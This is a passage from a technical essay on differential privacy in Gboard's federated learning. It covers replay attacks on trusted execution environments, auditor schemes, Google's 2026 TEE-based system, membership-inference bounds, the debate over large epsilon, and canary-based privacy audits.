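Local differential privacy does not rely on other phones. *Locally Differentially Private Online Federated Learning With Correlated Noise* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for permanent data holders that take part in every round and can therefore remember their earlier noise. It would suit phones poorly, because the noise in a sum over 6,500 phones would have about 81 times the standard deviation it has under central privacy. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor accuracy of local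 methods to each participant being protected only by their own noise.

### Replay attacks on trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) shifts much of the trust from the server's operator to the processor's manufacturer. The processor isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and signs a report containing a hash of the program. A phone can check this report before it sends any data.

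Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, show that DP-FTRL is vulnerable to replay even inside a TEE, because its noise is correlated. A TEE loses its memory in a crash, so the program has to save its state, encrypted, on an ordinary disk. The operator cannot read the saved state but can copy it and start the program several times from the same point.

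Suppose the program draws its noise from a fixed seed. The operator can run a round with Anna's phone and 6,499 fake phones that send zeros, then restart the program and repeat the round with only fake phones. Both results contain the same noise, so the difference between them is Anna's exact update.

Drawing fresh noise after every restart does not solve the problem. Suppose Anna's phone was the only real one in round 1, so the operator saw her update plus $z_1$. The operator then runs round 2 ten thousand times with only fake phones. Each result is $z_2 - \tfrac12 z_1$ with a new $z_2$, so the average is very close to $-\tfrac12 z_1$. The operator can use this average to estimate $z_1$, then subtract it from the round 1 result to closely approximate Anna's update. If the noise were independent across rounds, repeating round 2 would reveal nothing about round 1.

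The program could instead save no state and restart training from the beginning after each crash. But phones cannot tell whether a reported crash is real, so the operator could report a false one and secretly run the remaining rounds with fake phones, which would reveal more about the earlier noise. The privacy calculation would therefore have to count every crashed attempt as if it had run to completion, in addition to the new run.

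*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) found similar replay attacks on other TEE-based systems for federated learning. It also points out that the operator controls which messages reach the TEE, so the operator can exclude certain phones or, in systems with no minimum cohort size, reduce a round to a single phone. DP-FTRL would still protect that phone's owner, because the amount of noise does not depend on the number of participants, but the model would be worse. The paper proposes using several TEE servers that keep a shared ledger and check one another's inputs.

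### Randomly chosen phones as auditors

Takagi and Hasegawa prevent replays by having phones check that the operator runs each round only once. The system keeps a chain of signed records, one per round. Each record includes a hash of the previous one and lists the phones chosen for the round and the phones that will audit the next round.

For each round, the server starts a new TEE program, which loads the noise seed and the chain. The auditors, which are phones named in the latest record, check that the program is genuine and that they have not already approved another for the same point in the chain. If more than a set number of them sign, the program writes the next record, collects the encrypted updates and releases the noisy sum. A second copy would need signatures from the same phones, and the honest ones would not sign again.

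The program chooses the auditors at random, so a dishonest server cannot fill the list with its own phones. Takagi and Hasegawa considered a run of 10,000 rounds with ten million phones, where 10% of phones are corrupt and 10% of the available ones drop out. They calculated that 129 auditors per round are enough to keep the probability of a replay succeeding at any point in the run to at most $10^{-8}$. Each auditor receives about 5 KB and sends back 64 bytes. The whole run would require 1.29 million audits, or about one for every eight phones.

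This failure probability adds to $\delta$, and $10^{-8}$ is a hundred times the $\delta$ that Google uses for Gboard. A few more auditors would reduce it considerably. A harder problem is that the number of auditors needed rises quickly when fewer phones are online. If only half the phones are available and the server offers all its corrupt phones as candidates, the corrupt share of the pool rises from 10% to 20%. The scheme also needs a trusted authority to certify that the list of phones doesn't contain too many fakes.

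### Google's system of 2026

The system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 moves the entire training process into TEEs on Google's servers. They present it as the first federated learning system with a central differential privacy guarantee that outsiders can verify. Phones no longer compute model updates, but each one prepares and encrypts its training data and uploads the data once, whenever it is ready.

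The phone gets its encryption key from a key service that runs on a group of TEEs. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log for an entry that identifies the key service's software and for an access policy, which contains the full Python training program and the hashes of the software that will run it. The phone ties its upload to this policy, and the key service releases the decryption key only to TEEs that run the listed programs.

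Anyone can read the published program and check how it clips contributions and adds noise. Google can still supply settings while the program runs, and can keep secret how it transforms each user's data before training. Neither has to weaken the privacy guarantee, because the public program determines how it uses the settings, and the secret step processes each user's data separately.

One main TEE runs the program, checks the software on other TEEs, and then sends them work. In the published experiments, training used as few as 14 machines. The program can release results such as a noisy model to Google's engineers, but the uploads remain encrypted whenever they are outside the TEEs.

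The key service also blocks the replay attack. Whenever the program releases a result, it must simultaneously have the key service record which saved state belongs to that result. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its state after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, it can restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, because it has released nothing since round 200. It cannot restart from round 199, because it would then release a second version of the round 200 model with different noise.

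Takagi and Hasegawa criticise designs that replicate their state across several TEEs, as Google's key service does. Such designs require more trusted code, which is harder to verify, and some cannot recover if most of the machines fail. But phones in Google's system do not have to audit every round.

### Twice as many phones, each used less often

The older system missed most of the devices that could have taken part. When it trained a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, 35.5 million devices were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one. Devices that were often available, or available at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected.

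With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads for a Japanese model in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data. The runs on the old and new systems each had 3,000 rounds of 6,500 users, or 19.5 million contributions per run. Contributing phones averaged 2.3 contributions each in the old system and 1.1 in the new one.

The program can also space out each user's participations as far as possible. For the English model discussed earlier, the figures after 5,000 rounds imply a much lower squared sensitivity:

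| | Older system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Max participations $k$ | 8 | 3 |
| Min separation $b$ | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier for $\rho = 0.232$ | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Squared sensitivity | 42 | 12 |

The last row follows from $\rho = S^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which gives $S^2 = 2 \times 0.232 \times 9.54^2 \approx 42.2$ for the older system and $2 \times 0.232 \times 5.16^2 \approx 12.4$ for the new one. Going from eight participations to three would by itself lower the squared sensitivity by a factor of 2.7. The actual factor is 3.4, probably because a user's updates overlap less when they are further apart. The program also chooses a BLT to suit the new participation pattern.

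The new min separation is as large as the population allows. Dividing the model's 11.8 million uploads by 6,500 users per round gives a ceiling of about 1,815 rounds, which matches the reported 1,822 apart from rounding. With timers on phones, most Gboard models had stayed far below this ceiling.

Google tested English models from the new system on live Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best of them had $\rho = 0.215$, compared with 0.641 for the model in production, after adjusting for the difference in noise mechanisms. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the simple conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the production model. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed about the same. Training took three weeks, down from two months for the production model.

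### What users now have to trust

Users no longer have to take Google's word that the server adds the noise, but their training data now leave the phone. In the older system, a dishonest operator could at most obtain model updates. A serious flaw in the TEEs or the key service could now expose users' text. To limit this risk, the decryption keys expire after a set period, although Daly and colleagues say the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis. Expiry also limits training time. If keys last 30 days and collecting the data takes six days, 24 days remain to produce a model.

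The processor's isolation is not perfect either. In a side-channel attack, someone who controls the machine infers secret data from indirect signs, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have security limitations and that side channels could reveal something about the processing of individual users' data. Takagi and Hasegawa assume in their proof that no such attacks occur.

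Outside verification requires someone to read the published programs and confirm that they match the software in the log. Users also depend on their phones to check the log correctly before uploading, and on AMD and Intel, whose processors provide the TEEs.

The new system has so far trained models with up to ten million parameters, about the same size as before. Phones no longer do the training, so their memory and battery no longer limit the model's size. However, Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between machines. The published results also come from a single configuration per model.

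## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves open

Even users who trust whoever adds the noise have to judge what a published figure such as $\varepsilon = 8.9$ or $\rho = 0.2$ means for them. One way is to ask how reliably an attacker could tell whether a particular phone took part in training, an attack called membership inference.

### What an attacker could find out

The privacy proof holds even against an attacker who knows everyone else's data, sees the model after every round, and knows when Anna's phone would have taken part. As in the exact conversion from $\rho$ to $\varepsilon$, this evidence is equivalent to one draw from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 without Anna's data and at most $\mu = \sqrt{2\rho}$ with it.

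The attacker's best strategy is to set a threshold and conclude that Anna took part if the number exceeds it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-participants whom this rule wrongly picks out. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of participants whom it catches, and it satisfies

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}) + \mu\big).$$

For the 2022 Spanish model, $\rho = 0.81$ gives $\mu \approx 1.27$. An attacker who accepts 1% false positives sets the threshold at 2.33, and a participant's number exceeds it with probability $\Phi(-2.33 + 1.27)$, or about 14.6%. The table applies the formula to four levels of privacy from Gboard's models.

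| Model | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | at 1% FPR | at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil (best BLT run) | 0.014 | 0.98 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Strongest of the 2023 models | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.7% | 4.5% | 26% |
| Spanish, Spain (2022) | 0.81 | 8.9 | 3.5% | 14.6% | 50% |
| Portuguese, Portugal (2023) | 1.86 | 13.7 | 12% | 35% | 74% |

An attacker with a low true-positive rate can still be right in most of their accusations. If half of the candidates took part, an attacker at the 14.6% limit would miss 85% of the participants, but about 94% of their accusations would be correct.

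The same curve also limits how well an attacker can recover what someone typed, which needs protecting far more than the fact that they took part in keyboard training. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, explain that the false-positive rate can be read as the chance of guessing a secret without the model, and the true-positive rate as the highest possible chance with it. If an attacker has a one in a million chance of guessing Anna's card number, a model with $\rho = 0.81$ can raise it to at most about 1 in 4,000. With $\rho = 0.2$, the limit is about 1 in 53,000.

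Someone who knows only that $\varepsilon = 8.9$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$ can rule out much less, because some procedures with that guarantee would let an attacker identify 99.99% of participants with a 1% false positive rate. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend publishing $\mu$. They also show that ranking models by $\varepsilon$ can give the wrong order when $\delta$ differs. With Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ is a stronger guarantee than $\varepsilon = 6$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

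### The dispute over large epsilon

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide by researchers at Google, sorts user-level guarantees into three tiers:

1. Strong: $\varepsilon \le 1$.
2. Reasonable: $\varepsilon \le 10$.
3. Weak or none: $\varepsilon > 10$. Here the guide recommends further measures, such as audits or removing sensitive text before training.

Xu and Zhang place the Spanish model of 2020 in the third tier, its 2022 successor in the second, and the two models with $\varepsilon = 0.994$ in the first. The limit of $\varepsilon = 10$ comes from practice more than theory. The guide describes it as a widely used but undocumented target at which complex models still work acceptably, and notes that it lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of 22,026. The tiers also do not fix $\delta$. By Gomez and colleagues' figures, $\varepsilon = 10$ allows a true-positive rate of 37% at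 1% false positives if $\delta = 10^{-5}$, but only about 22% if $\delta = 10^{-9}$.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that the guarantee becomes meaningless when $\varepsilon$ is large. Differential privacy is attractive because a company can prove in advance that people are safe, and they say this advantage is lost if the company has to test the finished model for leaks anyway. According to *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2020), Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, considers $\varepsilon$ values as high as 14 pointless. The Google guide also cites *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022), by Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and two colleagues, for evidence that ordinary methods against overfitting sometimes protect data about as well as differential privacy with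 a large $\varepsilon$.

Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, replies that privacy risk is hard to estimate by any method, and that protections tested only against known attacks may fail against new ones. Cyffers also argues that a large $\varepsilon$ can be acceptable when there are many possible answers. In a yes-or-no survey that randomizes some answers, reporting the truth 75% of the time gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.1$. With 3,790 emoji to choose from, the same 75% gives $\varepsilon \approx 9.3$. But this example also supports the critics, because an attacker who had no idea which emoji someone chose could see the reported answer and guess correctly three times out of four.

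Experiments offer the defenders better support. The guide cites one in which training with $\varepsilon = 320$ per example made extracting text from a large language model 15 times less successful. But the attackers in such experiments know little about the training data. The guide concludes that only a small $\varepsilon$ gives real protection against attackers who know almost all of that data.

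Defenders also point out that the analysis is conservative, because it assumes that the attacker sees the model after every round. In the 2022 Spanish run, six participations can move the final running total by at most $6\zeta$, while the plain tree adds noise to it with a standard deviation of $7\sqrt6\,\zeta \approx 17\zeta$. If the attacker saw only that total, and ignoring momentum, $\mu$ would be 0.35 instead of 1.27, and the highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives would be 2.4%. This is a rough calculation and not a proof, because it ignores Anna's indirect influence through other phones' updates.

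Whether an attacker sees only the final model depends on the system. In the older system, an attacker who controls several phones can collect intermediate models. In Google's 2026 system, phones no longer download these models for training, so the argument that an attacker sees only the final model is stronger, provided the program releases few models during training.

McMahan and Thakurta consider even a very large $\rho$ a substantial step forward, because the training method then limits each user's influence and later versions can add more noise. They note that the 2020 US Census used $\rho = 2.63$, a weaker guarantee than their $\rho = 0.81$.

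The critics are right that $\varepsilon = 8.9$ is a weak guarantee on its own. But Google also publishes $\rho$ and the type of noise, and anyone can use these to calculate the much lower limit of 14.6%. Whether that limit, or Portugal's 35%, is low enough for private typing is a matter of judgement.

### Audits with random canary users

An audit attacks a real training run and measures how much the attack reveals. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit for federated training that needs only one run. It adds artificial users, called canaries, to the population. Each canary has a randomly chosen direction and sends an update of the maximum length in that direction whenever it takes part.

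After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model. In a model with $d$ weights, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the cosine for a canary that did not take part follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Participation shifts the cosine upwards. The auditor fits a second Gaussian to the cosines of participating canaries and calculates $\varepsilon$ from the difference between the two distributions.

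Andrew and colleagues tested this on Stack Overflow word prediction with 1,000 canaries among about 341,000 real users. Everyone took part once, and the noise was independent across rounds. For an attacker who sees every update, they used the largest cosine across all rounds.

| Noise multiplier | $\varepsilon$ from theory | Estimate, all updates visible | Estimate, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
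| 0 (clipping only) | infinite | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

The last column supports the defenders' argument about intermediate models. The estimates rose sharply when each canary took part up to eight times, which also supports limiting participation. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

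The estimates are imprecise, though. One, 382, is higher than the theoretical maximum of 300. More importantly, a low estimate shows only that this attack failed, and a better one might succeed. Andrew and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a bound on the worst case.

An audit can underestimate leakage, as Andrew and colleagues' comparison with an earlier method, *CANIFE* (2022), shows. CANIFE crafts a training example that should be easy to detect, estimates the leakage in single rounds, and combines the results as if the server sampled users at random and added independent noise. On a small image classifier with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 34.5, CANIFE's estimate was 0.88. Andrew and colleagues' attack on the same task established a statistical lower bound of 1.82, and their own estimate was 6.8.

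### An audit of correlated noise

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, adapted one-run auditing to tree-based DP-FTRL and the square-root factorization. A canary that joins in round $t$ changes $CX$ in proportion to column $c_t$ of $C$. An auditor who sees all the noisy running totals can recover the noisy version of $CX$, because the matrix $B$ is invertible. Each canary changes only one model weight. If $y$ is the column for that weight, the auditor calculates

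$$s = \frac{\langle c_t, y\rangle}{\lVert c_t\rVert}.$$

If real users' updates do not affect that weight, the score has mean 0 without the canary and $\zeta\lVert c_t\rVert$ with it. Its standard deviation is $\sigma\zeta$ in both cases, so the test uses all the evidence that correlated noise spreads across rounds. Agrawal and colleagues report a clear advantage over Andrew and colleagues' method, which uses only the most revealing round.

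The test used a simple CIFAR-10 image classifier trained for 128 rounds, with 5,000 canaries. It covered privacy for single images that each appeared once, so it provides no evidence about phone users who take part repeatedly.

An audit of DP-SGD with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 8 obtained a lower bound of 6.65 on $\varepsilon$. Two earlier one-run methods had found only 3.33 and 4.70. An attacker who sees every update can therefore learn most of what the theory allows, and better accounting could not reduce $\varepsilon$ much in that setting.

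### Several devices and shared secrets

The guarantee does not cover public web text used for pretraining, and it fails if the server is dishonest. It is also weaker for people with more than one device, because Gboard counts each device as a user. A person's phone and tablet can together move the noisy sums twice as far as one device, which makes $\rho$ up to four times as large. For the 2022 Spanish model, $\rho$ could rise from 0.81 to 3.24, and an attacker's highest possible true-positive rate at 1% false positives could rise from 14.6% to 59%.

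Doubling the noise would restore the original protection for people with two devices, but the model would be worse unless the cohort also doubled. Google could instead apply one participation limit to all devices on the same account, but the system would then have to identify which devices belong together.

Secrets that several people type cause a similar problem. If five flatmates all type their front-door code, $\rho$ for the group can be 25 times as large as for one person. With $\rho = 0.81$ for one person, the group's $\rho$ can be about 20, which is almost no protection. *How to DP-fy ML* describes group guarantees as an option, but protecting any five users together takes five times the noise.

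Hiding a project name known to 500 employees would take 500 times the noise needed to hide one user's data. That much noise would also hide new slang used by 500 people, which a keyboard is supposed to learn. Developers can filter out number sequences before training with little downside, but filters miss secrets that look like ordinary words.

### Successive models

The same phones can contribute to successive models, and their privacy losses add up. Xu and Zhang report $\varepsilon$ values of 8.9, 5.37 and 3.42 for three successive models in Spain, which correspond to $\rho$ of about 0.81, 0.35 and 0.15. They give no combined figure. For a phone that contributed as much as possible to all three, the total is $\rho = 1.31$, or $\varepsilon \approx 11.2$, which is in the guide's third tier even though each model alone is in the second.

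A phone could keep a running total of its own $\rho$ and stop contributing when it reaches a lifetime limit. This would shrink the pool of available phones, so the remaining ones would have to take part more often or the server would have to use smaller cohorts. Resetting the limit regularly would keep more phones available but weaken the long-term guarantee. Cyffers criticises Apple's first deployment of differential privacy for this reason. It allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 16 per day, so within days the total became too large to mean much.

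### Tuning on private data

Gboard's published privacy figures leave out the trial runs that Google used to choose the learning rate and clipping norm. Such runs can cause a large privacy loss, because small cohorts allow less noise.

Phones that take part in training download the trial models, but keyboard users do not otherwise receive them. Someone who learns only which of ten settings was chosen can increase their chance of guessing a secret at most tenfold.

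Tuning on public data, as Google does for the noise level, avoids the privacy loss of tuning on user data, but the chosen settings may work less well on real typing. Developers can also include the tuning runs in the privacy calculation, which leaves less of the privacy budget for the final model. *How to DP-fy ML* recommends that they at least state whether their guarantee covers tuning.

### Facts about a population

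Differential privacy limits only what a user's own participation adds to what others can infer about them. Suppose people who type the name of a certain drug often go on to type the name of a certain illness. With enough users, the model will learn the connection whether or not Anna takes part, and a colleague who knows she takes the drug could use the model to guess her illness.

No amount of noise can remove this risk and keep the model useful, because the purpose of training is to learn such patterns. Developers can avoid the risk only by declining to train on certain subjects or for certain tasks, which means giving up the feature. Cyffers considers this especially important when the prediction is itself the private fact, as when a model predicts mental illness from people's messages. Cyffers argues that differential privacy merely makes such harmful uses look acceptable.

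### Errors in code and accounting

The guarantee holds only if the proof is correct and the program matches it. The original DP-FTRL analysis of 2021 understated the effect of repeat participation, and software can contain similar mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues introduced three errors into DP-SGD training with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 8:

| Error | True $\varepsilon$ | Lower bound from the audit |
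|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the actual clipping norm | 21.98 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.12 | 9.78 |
| Twice the sampling rate used in the calculation | 18.88 | 16.16 |

The audit exposed all three, while one earlier method caught two and the other caught none. The audit would probably miss an error that raised $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 9, since it measured an $\varepsilon$ of only 6.65 when the code was correct. An audit of the final model alone would miss far larger errors. In Andrew and colleagues' experiment, such an audit estimated an $\varepsilon$ of 0.57 for a run with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 30.

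Publishing the code lets outsiders look for mistakes that an audit misses, but this helps only if someone checks both the code and the proof.
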